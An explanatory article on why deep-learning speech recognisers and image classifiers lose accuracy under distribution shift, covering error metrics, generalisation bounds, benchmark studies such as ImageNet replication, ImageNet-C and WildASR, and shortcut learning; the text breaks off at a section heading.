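# Why deep learning systems for speech and vision fail on inputs unlike their training data

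## How do speech and vision systems learn from examples, and what does a test score promise?

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into text. Image classification assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Engineers now build both kinds of system with deep learning. They take a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and tune those numbers on examples until the outputs match the right answers. The resulting systems do very well on familiar material, and on some tests they match or beat people. But they can go badly wrong on a child's voice, an object against an odd background, or a change too slight for anyone to notice. Researchers call this brittleness. Understanding how a brittle system can have excellent test scores requires knowing what the training procedure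 optimises and what the usual test measures.

### The training recipe

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, commonly 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. For speech, software first cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, typically a hundred a second, and measures each frame's energy in several dozen frequency bands. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other, so the speech recogniser also works on something much like a picture.

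The network transforms this grid in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to them (such as replacing every negative value with zero), and passes the results to the next layer. In an image classifier, the last layer outputs a probability for each category. The multipliers in these sums, called weights, start out random, so the probabilities are useless at first.

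Training needs examples with known answers: pictures with category labels, or recordings with transcripts. For each example a formula called the loss measures how bad the output is. The usual choice for images is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right answer, so that a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Training lowers the average of this loss over the n training examples:

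L(w) = (1/n) Σ loss(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is an input, y_i its right answer, and f_w the function that the network computes with weights w. Gradient descent uses calculus to find the slope of L with respect to each weight, then moves each weight a small step downhill, w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of examples at a time. When the engineers stop training, they have one fixed function from inputs to outputs, called the learned mapping. Nobody wrote that function by hand, and information about cats or consonants enters the procedure only through the examples.

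Speech is harder to train on because transcripts vary in length and nobody marks which instant of sound belongs to which letter. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to handle this. In one, the network outputs a letter or a blank for every frame, and the loss sums the probabilities of all the frame-by-frame sequences that give the right transcript once repeats are merged and blanks removed. In another, the network produces the text piece by piece, basing each piece on the sound and the text so far, so it also learns which words tend to follow which. Many current systems first train on audio without transcripts, or use large numbers of imperfect transcripts from the web. All of these systems still learn by adjusting weights to lower an average loss over a collection of examples.

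This recipe displaced a good deal of human design in both fields. Speech recognisers used to be pipelines of separately built parts (an acoustic model, a pronunciation dictionary, a language model), each of which called for its own expertise. Neural networks first replaced the statistical core of the acoustic model and later, in the "end-to-end" systems that Tabrej and colleagues survey, the whole pipeline. In vision, researchers used to summarise each image with features of their own devising and train a comparatively simple classifier on the summary. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, ran both generations on ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which much of the field's progress took place. A system using Fisher vectors, a leading hand-designed summary, labelled 35.1% of the test photographs correctly. AlexNet, the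 network that began the changeover in 2012, reached 56.5%, and the best network in the comparison, from 2018, reached 82.9%. The first of these gaps is somewhat inflated, since their home-made Fisher vector system scored well below the published results for that method. The direction of the change is not in dispute. (Some hand design survives in speech: the spectrogram itself is a human choice about which aspects of sound to keep.)

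### Accuracy and word error rate

The standard score for an image classifier is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier gives the labelled category the highest probability. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the label is among the five most probable categories.

Transcripts call for something else, because they can go wrong in several places at once. The usual measure is the word error rate (WER). One aligns the system's transcript with a correct reference so that they differ by as few edits as possible, counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I, and divides by the number N of words actually spoken:

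WER = (S + D + I) / N

If someone says "turn the kitchen light off" and the system writes "turn the chicken light", the transcript has one substitution and one deletion in five spoken words, a word error rate (WER) of 40%. WER can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors but not as spoken words. If a speaker says only "stop" and the system writes "stop the music please", the three insertions are divided by one spoken word, which gives a WER of 300%. WER also counts every mistake equally. Tabrej and colleagues point out that writing "to" for "two" does less damage than writing "except" for "accept", yet each counts as one error.

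### What a test score guarantees

A score of either kind is an average over the examples someone happened to collect. People who plan to use the system want to know how it will perform on new inputs, and statistics can connect the score to that performance under certain assumptions.

Imagine a source that produces pairs of inputs and right answers, (x, y), with certain frequencies: so many dogs, so many fire engines, so much blur, so many pictures taken indoors. Call this distribution P. The expected error of a classifier f under P is the probability that f gets the next pair wrong:

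err_P(f) = P( f(x) ≠ y )

Nobody can observe this number directly, because that would take every pair the source might ever produce, but a test set gives an estimate. The standard assumption is that the test examples are drawn independently from the training distribution, the same P that produced the training examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) notes that in practice researchers secure this by randomly splitting one collection into a training set and a test set. The assumption therefore holds more or less by construction on a benchmark, but it may fail in use. *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation* (2013) already listed speech recognition among the applications where training and test data differ in distribution.

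Given the assumption, the guarantee is easy to work out. Write 1 for each test image that f gets wrong and 0 for each that it gets right. The measured error is the average of these ones and zeros, and each of them equals 1 with probability err_P(f). Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963 about averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how far such an average strays from its expected value. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the bound for held-out test data in this way, one direction at a time. Adding the two directions gives, for n test images and any margin ε,

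Pr( |measured error − err_P(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 10,000, that is √(3.69 / 20,000), or 0.0136, so the expected error lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one, unless the test set was an unusually lucky or unlucky draw. With the same caveat, a classifier that gets 5% of the 10,000 images wrong has an expected error between 3.6% and 6.4%.

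This result holds for any f, regardless of its number of weights or how it was trained, provided the test images played no part in choosing f. It is also conservative. In *Generalization in Classification*, the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning uses the normal (bell-curve) approximation to get a margin of one percentage point for 10,000 examples, and even that assumes the worst case, a true error near 50%. For a true error near 5%, the same approximation gives about 0.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

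Hoeffding's inequality is harder to apply to speech. It requires quantities with a known upper limit, and WER has none. It also requires independent draws, but a recogniser that gets one of a speaker's words wrong will probably get others wrong too. Ten thousand words from twenty speakers are therefore much closer to twenty independent draws than to ten thousand, and a margin of error computed from the raw number of words is too narrow. The inequality does apply to the share of recordings with at least one error, provided each recording comes from a different speaker.

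The condition on how f is chosen also matters, because researchers use the same test set for years. If a thousand networks exist before anyone looks at the test images, the margin that covers all of them at once only widens from 1.4 to 2.3 points. That margin can fail for a new network that people design after looking at the test scores. *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a 2021 textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, gives an extreme case for a task with two possible answers. Someone takes a large number of classifiers that guess at random, keeps those that happen to beat 50% on the test set, and combines them by majority vote. With ten thousand classifiers and ten thousand test items, a rough calculation puts the vote's test score at roughly 70%, but its accuracy on new data is still 50%. Ordinary research practice does not seem to come near this worst case.

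### When the inputs come from somewhere else

The evidence for that last claim comes from Recht and colleagues, who collected new test images for ImageNet by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model they tried did worse on the new images. To find out why, they split the difference between old and new error into parts. Let S be the old test set, from distribution D, and S′ the new one, from distribution D′, and let L stand for the error on each. Then

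L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first bracket is the effect of tuning models to the old test set. The last is random sampling error in the new one, which with 10,000 images is about one percentage point, far less than the drop the researchers saw. Tuning is also an unlikely explanation, because newer models had more opportunity for it yet lost less accuracy than older ones. That leaves the difference between D and D′, two distributions that they had tried hard to make identical. The order of the models, however, hardly changed. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* extends this finding to the ImageNet era as a whole, in which model rankings replicate from one dataset to another to a surprising degree but accuracy figures do not, even when the datasets are similar. Test scores can therefore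 give a buyer some confidence in choosing between two classifiers, but they don't reliably predict how often the chosen one will be wrong.

Hoeffding's inequality was never going to help here, because it ties the measured error to the expected error under the distribution that the test examples came from, and to no other. Suppose the system now meets inputs from a different distribution Q. How much worse can it get? The simplest answer uses the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event:

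TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with nothing in common. Now let A be the event "f gets this input wrong". Its probability is err_P(f) under P and err_Q(f) under Q, and by definition these two numbers cannot differ by more than the largest difference there is. Therefore

err_Q(f) ≤ err_P(f) + TV(P, Q)

With a distance of 0.3, an error of 5% can rise to at most 35%. Suppose a device that sorts spoken commands has a 5% error on adult voices, the only voices in its training data, and is then used where children give 30% of the commands, so that the distance is 0.3. If it gets every child's command wrong, the overall error is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 100%, or 33.5%. If it gets one in ten of the children's commands wrong, the overall error is 6.5%, and if it gets none wrong, the error falls to 3.5%. The distance and the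 adult test score are the same in all three cases, so neither helps to distinguish them.

The bound is often too high to be useful. Suppose a camera prints a small date in the corner of each picture, but no training picture had one. The event "there is a date in the corner" has probability 0 under P and 1 under Q, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows any error rate, although a person would hardly notice the date. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) criticize bounds of this type because the distance can't be estimated accurately from finite samples, and because it takes every possible event into account, including those unrelated to the classifier's mistakes.

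Their own bound replaces total variation with a distance d that looks only at the places where two rules from the class under study could disagree:

err_Q(f) ≤ err_P(f) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

One can estimate d from unlabelled inputs, roughly by training a classifier to tell inputs from P and Q apart. The last term, λ, is the combined error on P and Q of the best single rule in the class. If no rule does well on both, learning from P alone is unlikely to work on Q. This bound is a real improvement for simple classifiers, but probably a much smaller one for deep networks. A network flexible enough to memorise random labels, as large ones are, can tell almost any two samples apart, which pushes the estimate of d towards its maximum. λ also depends on the right answers under Q, which the user usually doesn't have.

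### Distribution shift, brittleness and overfitting

A distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution of inputs a system receives in use. Inputs drawn from the training distribution are in-distribution, and inputs drawn from a different one are out-of-distribution. A shift may introduce new kinds of input, as when a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, a corpus of people reading audiobooks aloud, has to transcribe a dinner party through a microphone across the room. It may also change only the proportions of existing kinds. Suppose a classifier gets 2% of daytime pictures and 20% of night-time pictures wrong, and that 95% of its training and test pictures show daytime and the rest show night. Its test error is 2.9%. On a security camera that takes 90% of its pictures at night, its error is 18.2%, although there are no new kinds of picture and the mapping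 from pictures to labels hasn't changed.

A learned mapping is brittle if it is accurate on familiar inputs but much less accurate after changes that leave the right answer the same. A cough in the background does not turn "stop" into another word, and a cow on a beach is still a cow, so a system that fails on these inputs has failed at its task. Brittleness is a property of the mapping, whereas distribution shift is a change in the data, and even a large shift may do no harm. The device in the example above received the same 30% share of children's voices each time, but it was brittle only if it got many of them wrong.

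Brittleness is easy to confuse with overfitting, an older and better understood problem. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new examples from the same distribution. In the extreme case, a program stores every training image with its label and guesses at random on any other image, so it makes no errors in training but does no better than chance on new images. An ordinary held-out test exposes overfitting. A brittle network passes that test but fails when the inputs change in other ways. It might score 99% on its training images, 95% on new images of the same kind and 60% once the backgrounds change, whereas an overfitted network might score only 70% on new images of the same kind. Geirhos and colleagues make the same distinction, and they trace many failures outside the training distribution to shortcuts, which are decision rules that work on that distribution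 but not on the task itself.

More examples from P reduce overfitting, because it becomes harder to find a rule that fits them all by memorizing, but they may not reduce brittleness. The average loss that gradient descent lowers includes only inputs that P produces, so two mappings can agree on all of those inputs, with the same loss and the same test score, and give different answers on every other input.

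## How far does accuracy fall on unfamiliar inputs?

How far accuracy falls depends a good deal on what has changed. Sometimes only the recording or image quality is worse, as when a telephone line cuts off the upper frequencies of a voice or fog washes out a photograph. Sometimes the speaker or object is unfamiliar. A child may talk to a recogniser trained mostly on adults, or a classifier trained on pictures from the late 2000s may have to label a current mobile phone. The content can also change. People answer in one word or break off mid-sentence, and a hen may appear as a plush toy or a tattoo. Finally, an input may combine things that rarely occur together in the training data. Bilingual speakers often switch languages halfway through, although most training recordings stay in one language, and a chair may be lying on a bed when most photographs show chairs upright on a floor. Everyday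 use tends to mix these changes (a child's voice often comes with a noisy kitchen), so it is hard to say how much any one of them reduces accuracy.

### Image classifiers in 2019

Recht and colleagues tried to avoid any shift when they collected a new ImageNet test set, so the shift it contains is very mild. They took candidate photographs from Flickr, the original source, kept to uploads from about the same years, and gave paid workers the original instructions for checking the labels. Accuracy still fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. On a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, the best network lost only 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, but its error rate nearly tripled. The new images were apparently a little harder. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidates,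 accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level. The choice of which photographs to keep therefore changed ImageNet accuracy by more than ten points, even though the task was the same.

For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes, and randomly assigned the room, the object's rotation and the camera position. In ordinary photographs, by contrast, a frying pan usually sits on a stove and faces the viewer. The collection has 50,000 images in 313 categories, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet's. On the shared categories, leading classifiers' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. Background, rotation and viewpoint all varied at once, so the result does not show how much each contributed to the drop.

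*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduces ImageNet-C, which digitally corrupts ImageNet's test images without changing the objects in them. It uses 15 types of corruption, such as blur, static, artificial snow and heavy compression, at five strengths each. A standard ResNet-50, a network design from 2015, labels about 76% of the clean images correctly but only about 39% of the corrupted ones on average.

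To compare networks, they also measured how much each one's error rises, relative to the rise for AlexNet:

relative corruption error = Σ_s (E_f,s − E_f,0) / Σ_s (E_A,s − E_A,0)

Here E_f,s is the error of network f at corruption strength s, E_f,0 is its error on clean images, and A is AlexNet. Suppose a corruption raises AlexNet's error from 40% to 70% and a newer network's from 20% to 50%. The newer network is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images, but its ratio is 1 because both networks' errors rose by 30 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in this ratio between AlexNet and the ResNets. Over several years, classifiers had become more accurate on corrupted images mainly because they had become more accurate in general.

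*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the objection that tests of this design treat every corrupted image as the system's first encounter with that corruption, even if it has already processed many like it. A camera with a scratched lens produces the same scratch in every picture, and a system that adapted to it might do much better than its ImageNet-C score suggests. The objection is fair for fixed equipment, but less so for a car that drives into fog.

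### Shifts that grow by degrees

*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tests how severe a shift such as snow must be before a classifier fails, which a test with only one level of snow can't show. The researchers generated pictures with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from text descriptions. For each of 100 ImageNet categories and 14 shifts, they trained a small add-on to the program, whose strength they could increase step by step while the object kept roughly the same shape. Six of the shifts are weather (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust, sandstorm) and eight are styles, such as cartoon, sculpture and tattoo. They ran more than 40 classifiers on about 192,000 images.

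A ResNet-50 labelled 91% of the unshifted pictures correctly. As the shift grew stronger over five levels, its accuracy fell to 90%, 89%, 85%, 80% and 72%, with about two thirds of the loss in the last two steps. ConvNeXt-Tiny and the large version of DINOv2 both started at 92%, but at the strongest level ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 77% and DINOv2 scored 86%. The training recipe also made a difference. ViT and DeiT-3 have nearly the same design and were trained on the same pictures, yet their relative corruption errors were 0.93 and 0.61.

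The ranking of the classifiers also changed with the type and strength of the shift. In the painting style, ViT did better than the other designs at low strength and worse at high strength. Snow reduced accuracy gradually, whereas the cartoon style tended to cause abrupt failures at medium strength. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that one reason for these abrupt failures is that "comic book" is itself an ImageNet category, so a classifier may label the style instead of the animal.

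The best scores here may be too high. The researchers used a filter built from DINOv2 and CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images, to remove generated images in which the object had become unrecognisable. Pictures that those two networks could not match to the category were therefore more likely to be removed, which probably raises both networks' scores. The generated pictures also seem easier to classify than real photographs. ResNet-50 gets 91% on the unshifted generated pictures but only about 80% on the ordinary ImageNet test, and a classifier did worse on real photographs of bad weather than on the generated versions. The researchers attributed the weather result to other differences in the real photographs, such as image quality and size, but those differences would also affect a classifier in real use. Every system in the comparison assigns images to categories, so the results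 may not carry over to the large multimodal models that now answer questions about pictures.

### Speech recognisers in 2026

*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements for speech. The researchers work at Boson AI, a voice-AI company with a commercial interest in how people judge speech technology, though the comparison includes none of its products. Their benchmark, WildASR, covers English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They tested seven recognisers: Whisper Large V3 and GPT-4o Transcribe from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, Qwen2-Audio from Alibaba, Nova 2 from Deepgram and Scribe V1 from ElevenLabs.

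WildASR has three parts. The first covers the acoustic environment, using recordings of read and conversational speech processed to imitate an echoing room, a distant microphone, a telephone line, an overloaded microphone, or bursts of noise between stretches of speech. The words stay the same, so any extra errors come from the processing. The second, in English and Chinese only, has speech from children, older adults and people with various accents. The third has very short utterances, recordings that break off early, and speech that mixes English with another language. The table gives the English WER, in percent, of the best, middle and worst of the seven systems in each condition. The first seven rows use read speech.

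| Condition | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Echoing room | 4.1 | 5.1 | 31.0 |
| Distant microphone | 5.1 | 6.5 | 71.0 |
| Landline telephone | 2.9 | 4.2 | 48.3 |
| Older mobile telephone | 3.1 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| Overloaded microphone | 5.6 | 8.5 | 60.4 |
| Bursts of noise | 3.1 | 5.5 | 11.3 |
| Various accents | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Older adults | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.9 |
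| Children | 18.2 | 26.7 | 29.4 |
| Fewer than six words | 38.7 | 43.2 | 73.9 |
| Recording breaks off | 10.6 | 13.0 | 38.1 |

Most of these systems remain accurate on read English even when the sound is poor. The averages that Tay and colleagues report look worse because one system sometimes fails badly. With the distant microphone, the average error rate is 15.8%, but six of the seven systems stay below 9% and Nova 2 reaches 71%. On the landline, the outlier is Qwen2-Audio.

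The study's most striking result is the rise in Gemini 3 Pro's error rate, averaged over the four languages, from 3.8% on clean read speech to 61.2% on conversational speech with bursts of noise. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, the researchers count wrong characters instead of wrong words. The three or five bursts each last 0.2 or 0.4 seconds and fall between fragments of speech, so none covers a word.

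However, the comparison changes both the type of speech and the noise. Conversation is hard even without added noise. The seven systems' average error on the clean conversational recordings was 19.9% in English, 14.6% in Chinese, 19.7% in Japanese and 19.5% in Korean. On read speech, the bursts alone raise Gemini 3 Pro's error only from 3.8% to about 6.5%. Neither change alone seems to account for anything close to 61.2%, so most of the added error must come from the combination, which a test that varied one factor at a time on read speech would have missed.

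Other systems show the same interaction. With bursts of noise, the average error on conversation rose to 87.6% in English, 138.7% in Japanese and 140.5% in Korean, but only to 24.9% in Chinese. Transcripts with error rates above 100% must contain a good deal of extra text. The small rise in Chinese suggests that results from one language may not hold for another.

### Who is speaking

Children are the only group of English speakers in WildASR for whom all seven systems do badly. The lowest WER is 18.2%, again from Gemini 3 Pro. To test whether the children's choice of words was the cause, Tay and colleagues had a speech synthesiser read the same transcripts in children's voices. Whisper got 3.7% of the words wrong on the synthetic recordings and 21.7% on the real ones, so neither the words nor a high-pitched voice alone explains the errors. The researchers point to hesitation and unsteady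 articulation, which the synthesiser did not reproduce. Their English set has only 300 recordings of children, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall result.

The results for older adults and for accents are good, though they look slightly better in the table than they are. The systems made fewer errors on older speakers than on the clean recordings in the first row, probably because the sentences were easier. Age is very unlikely to explain the difference, and "older" begins at 50. The accents include Canadian and Australian as well as German and others, so not all of them are difficult. Six of the seven systems did much worse in Chinese, with error rates between 37.9% and 62.5% on regional varieties of Mandarin. Qwen2-Audio had an error rate of 7.5%, perhaps because its training data covered more Chinese.

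Some of the Chinese figures also depend on how the researchers worded their instructions. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with ten wordings of the same written instruction to transcribe the recording. On Chinese children's speech, the error rate had a standard deviation of 46.1 points across wordings, while in English the standard deviation never exceeded 0.6 points. A Chinese score from a single wording is therefore weak evidence of what the system can do.

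Earlier work had found large differences in accuracy between groups of native speakers. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran recorded interviews with Black and white Americans through five commercial recognisers, from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large for identical phrases from both groups, so it came from the sound of the speech rather than from vocabulary or grammar.

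Those five systems are long out of date, and newer evidence is only indirect. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), who work at Hume AI, another voice-AI company, tested 40 recognisers on private English recordings in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*. They compared native with non-native speakers but did not report results by race, so their results cannot show whether the racial gap found in 2020 has closed. The ten best systems had error rates between 4.4% and 7.0% for native speakers, and between 6.6% and 13.0% for speakers from places where English is a common second language, such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines. The difference between native and non-native speakers was about 2 percentage points for Scribe and 8 for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. These error rates are much lower than those of 2020, but they still differ between groups. The sample is small, with ten clips for each of 23 accents,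 or about an hour of speech in all.

Ayllon and colleagues add that comparing American accents with all others would have hidden much of this, because it groups other native accents with harder non-native ones. That may partly explain why the accent scores in WildASR look so good.

In the Hume tests, error rates also depended heavily on the kind of background sound. The ten best systems got 2.6% to 4.0% of words wrong with music behind the speaker, and 12.5% to 19.5% wrong with crowd chatter, traffic and similar noise. The speaker's mood mattered too. Scribe's error rate was 7.8% on excited or laughing speech and 4.2% on angry or frightened speech. On conversation, the median error rate across the systems was 9.6%, about half the English average that Tay and colleagues found on WildASR's conversational recordings. The two teams used different recordings and different systems, so neither result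 can be taken as a general error rate for conversation.

### What people say, and what nobody said

Very short utterances produced the highest English error rates in WildASR, from 38.7% to 73.9%. The rates are high partly because one wrong word in a two-word reply already gives a WER of 50%. But many of the transcripts were also far from what was said. In one case somebody said "who identified" before the recording stopped, and the transcript read "I don't know if I can." Fluent text that nobody spoke is called a hallucination.

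Because WER weighs all mistakes equally, Tay and colleagues also report a hallucination error rate, which is meant to capture errors of meaning. Across systems, the English rate ranged from 20.5% to 38.5% on short utterances and from 6.1% to 12.4% on recordings that broke off. Mixed-language speech gave the widest range, from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Pro on Chinese mixed with English to 85.7% for Qwen2-Audio on Korean mixed with English. Nova 2's transcripts of mixed Chinese and English had an ordinary error rate of 33.7% but a hallucination error rate of 68.4%, so the ordinary rate alone would make them seem much more reliable than they were.

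These failures count as brittleness only if people can understand the recordings. Tay and colleagues had human annotators transcribe samples from the benchmark, and their average error was 4.7%, so the recordings are generally intelligible. That average covers the whole benchmark and does not show how well people did on children's speech or one-word replies in particular.

A rise in error rate on unfamiliar inputs overstates the effect of the shift if the error rate on familiar inputs was artificially low. Ayllon and colleagues checked 11 speech recognisers from a public leaderboard for this problem on VoxPopuli, a widely used collection of speeches from the European Parliament. They looked for cases where the official transcript was wrong and a system reproduced the mistake. They also silenced names and numbers in the audio and checked whether the missing words still appeared in the output.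 Most of the 11 systems showed signs of tuning to the benchmark on at least one of four such checks. Unlike on ImageNet, tuning now seems to be a real part of the problem in speech, and some of the apparent loss on new recordings is probably due to inflated benchmark scores.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted networks' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data and found that the points often lie close to a rising straight line. This pattern held for new versions of ImageNet, satellite pictures and wildlife photographs, but it was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for microscope slides of tissue from different hospitals. Where the pattern holds, a network that does better on familiar data will usually do better on the shifted data too, and the line predicts by how much.

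It does not follow that the shift is harmless. For the new ImageNet test set, the line that Recht and colleagues fitted is

acc_new = 1.11 · acc_orig − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. Each point gained on the old test brings about 1.1 points on the new one, but a network would need 100% on the old test to reach about 91% on the new one.

The line also gives a way to tell whether a network is unusually robust or just good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the difference effective robustness:

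effective robustness(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_familiar(f))

Here β is the accuracy on shifted data that the line predicts from accuracy on familiar data. For a network that scores 80% on the old ImageNet test, the line predicts 1.11 × 80 − 20.2, or 68.6%, on the new images. If the network gets 73%, its effective robustness is 4.4 points, but if it gets 68.6%, that figure is zero, even though the network may beat most others on both tests. The best network in the ImageNet replication scored 82.9% on the old test and 72.2% on the new one, which gives it an effective robustness of just 0.4 points.

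A straight line in raw percentages must fail for weak classifiers, because accuracy cannot go below zero. The hand-designed Fisher vector system scored 35.1% on the old test and 24.1% on the new one. The straight-line formula predicts 18.8% on the new test, which would give the system an effective robustness of 5.3 points, more than any of the leading networks. This advantage is mostly an artefact of the straight line. Converting each accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)) stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a line through AlexNet and the best network predicts about 26% for the Fisher vectors, slightly above their actual score.

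Dünkel and colleagues used the same idea to ask whether bigger networks are more robust. Within the DeiT-3 family, larger versions were more accurate on both shifted and unshifted pictures. After the researchers accounted for accuracy on unshifted pictures, the advantage of size disappeared, and the remaining correlation was slightly negative (−0.36). CLIP fits this pattern less well. One of its larger versions was less accurate than ResNet-50 on unshifted pictures (87% against 91%) but ten points more accurate when the shift was at full strength, although the filter may have contributed to that lead.

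For speech, there was little evidence on whether accuracy on familiar inputs predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones until Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, trained 40 small networks to recognise 35 spoken commands. They tested the networks on clean recordings and on the same recordings with noise added at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels, where the speech has about three times the power of the noise. When the networks were trained on clean speech, a straight line relating clean accuracy to noisy accuracy accounted for 71% of the variation in noisy accuracy (R² = 0.71). The thirty best networks lay close to the line, and the weaker ones were more scattered. When the training data also included noise, the line accounted for more than 87% of the variation. It was also flatter, so a given difference in clean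 accuracy between two networks corresponded to a smaller difference in noisy accuracy.

The pattern was less clear when the commands came from other collections, with new speakers and recording conditions. These changes also reduced accuracy only slightly. After training on clean recordings, the best error rate was 2.7% on the original test and 2.8% on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, compared with 12.5% to 15.0% on the three noisy tests. The Common Voice test was easier, however, because it had only 12 commands to choose from. When Baranger and Maison gave the networks input features from HuBERT, a large network that had already learned from unlabelled speech, the pattern almost disappeared. This is only weak evidence against the pattern, because all the networks then scored about equally well.

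Baranger and Maison ran their study partly to check a warning from vision research. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) had found that noisy data and irrelevant features can break the correlation. Baranger and Maison found no such effect from noise in their recordings, but a simple example shows that the correlation can even be negative. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels. In the familiar pictures, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand, while in the shifted pictures only 5% of each do. A network that uses the animal's shape gets 90% right on both sets. A network that uses the background gets 95% right on the familiar pictures and 5% on the shifted ones. If a network uses the background in a randomly chosen share q of the pictures and the shape in the rest, its percentage accuracy is 90 + 5q on the familiar pictures and 90 −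 85q on the shifted ones. As q rises, the network loses 17 points on the shifted pictures for every point it gains on the familiar ones, so anyone who chooses the network with the best score on familiar pictures will get the one that fails most often on the shifted ones.

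## Why do networks rely on cues that merely accompany the right answer?

A network that tells cows from camels by the grass or sand around them is using a shortcut. Grass is an accompanying cue because it tends to appear with cows but isn't part of them. A core cue, such as the animal's outline, is part of what the network should recognise.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule for labelling pictures that works on the training examples and passes the ordinary test on familiar data, but fails once the data change in a way that should not matter. Most possible rules fail even on the training examples. Overfitted rules fit those examples but fail the ordinary test. The rules that pass both include shortcuts and, if the network can learn it, the intended rule.

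In one demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate the training pictures, and would also work on test pictures like them. The network could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. It relied on position, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance. People would use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours shape over the other two cues. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the picture, could not have learned this shortcut.

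### When the shortcut is the best rule

Position and shape each separated the stars from the moons perfectly in the training data. In such cases, which cue the network learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well. Often, though, one cue is more reliable than the other in the training data.

Take the cows and camels again, in equal numbers, and give the network two cues. The outline c is +1 if it looks like a cow's and −1 if it looks like a camel's. The background b is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Bushes and distance often obscure the animal, so the outline agrees with the label in only 80% of the pictures, while the background agrees in 95%. Assume also that the two cues err independently once the label is fixed. Bayes' rule then gives the logarithm of the odds that the animal is a cow:

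ln [ P(cow | c, b) / P(camel | c, b) ] = c · ln(0.80 / 0.20) + b · ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 1.39c + 2.94b

These weights give the lowest average loss achievable from the two cues on the training distribution. Because 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the background always determines the answer, and a conflicting outline only lowers the network's confidence. For a cow with a clear outline standing on sand, the sum is about −1.6, so the network gives "camel" a probability of 83%.

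| Rule | Background as in training | Background random | Background reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights for the training data | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Outline only | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Relying on the background is statistically sound on the training data. The two cues disagree in 23% of the training pictures, and the background is right in most of those (19% of all pictures), so a network that relied on the outline instead would make more errors. Its average loss would also be about 0.50 instead of 0.16, so gradient descent would tend to move away from that solution. Training on more pictures from the same source would only make the estimates of the two weights more precise. We think the outline should decide because we know that a cow keeps its shape when it leaves the grass, and the data doesn't contain that knowledge.

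The result depends on the numbers. Three independent core cues, each 80% reliable, would together outweigh the background whenever all three opposed it, since each would contribute about 1.39 to the log-odds, for a total of about 4.16. Real networks combine many overlapping cues, so researchers need experiments to find out which ones determine the output.

### When the place gives the answer away

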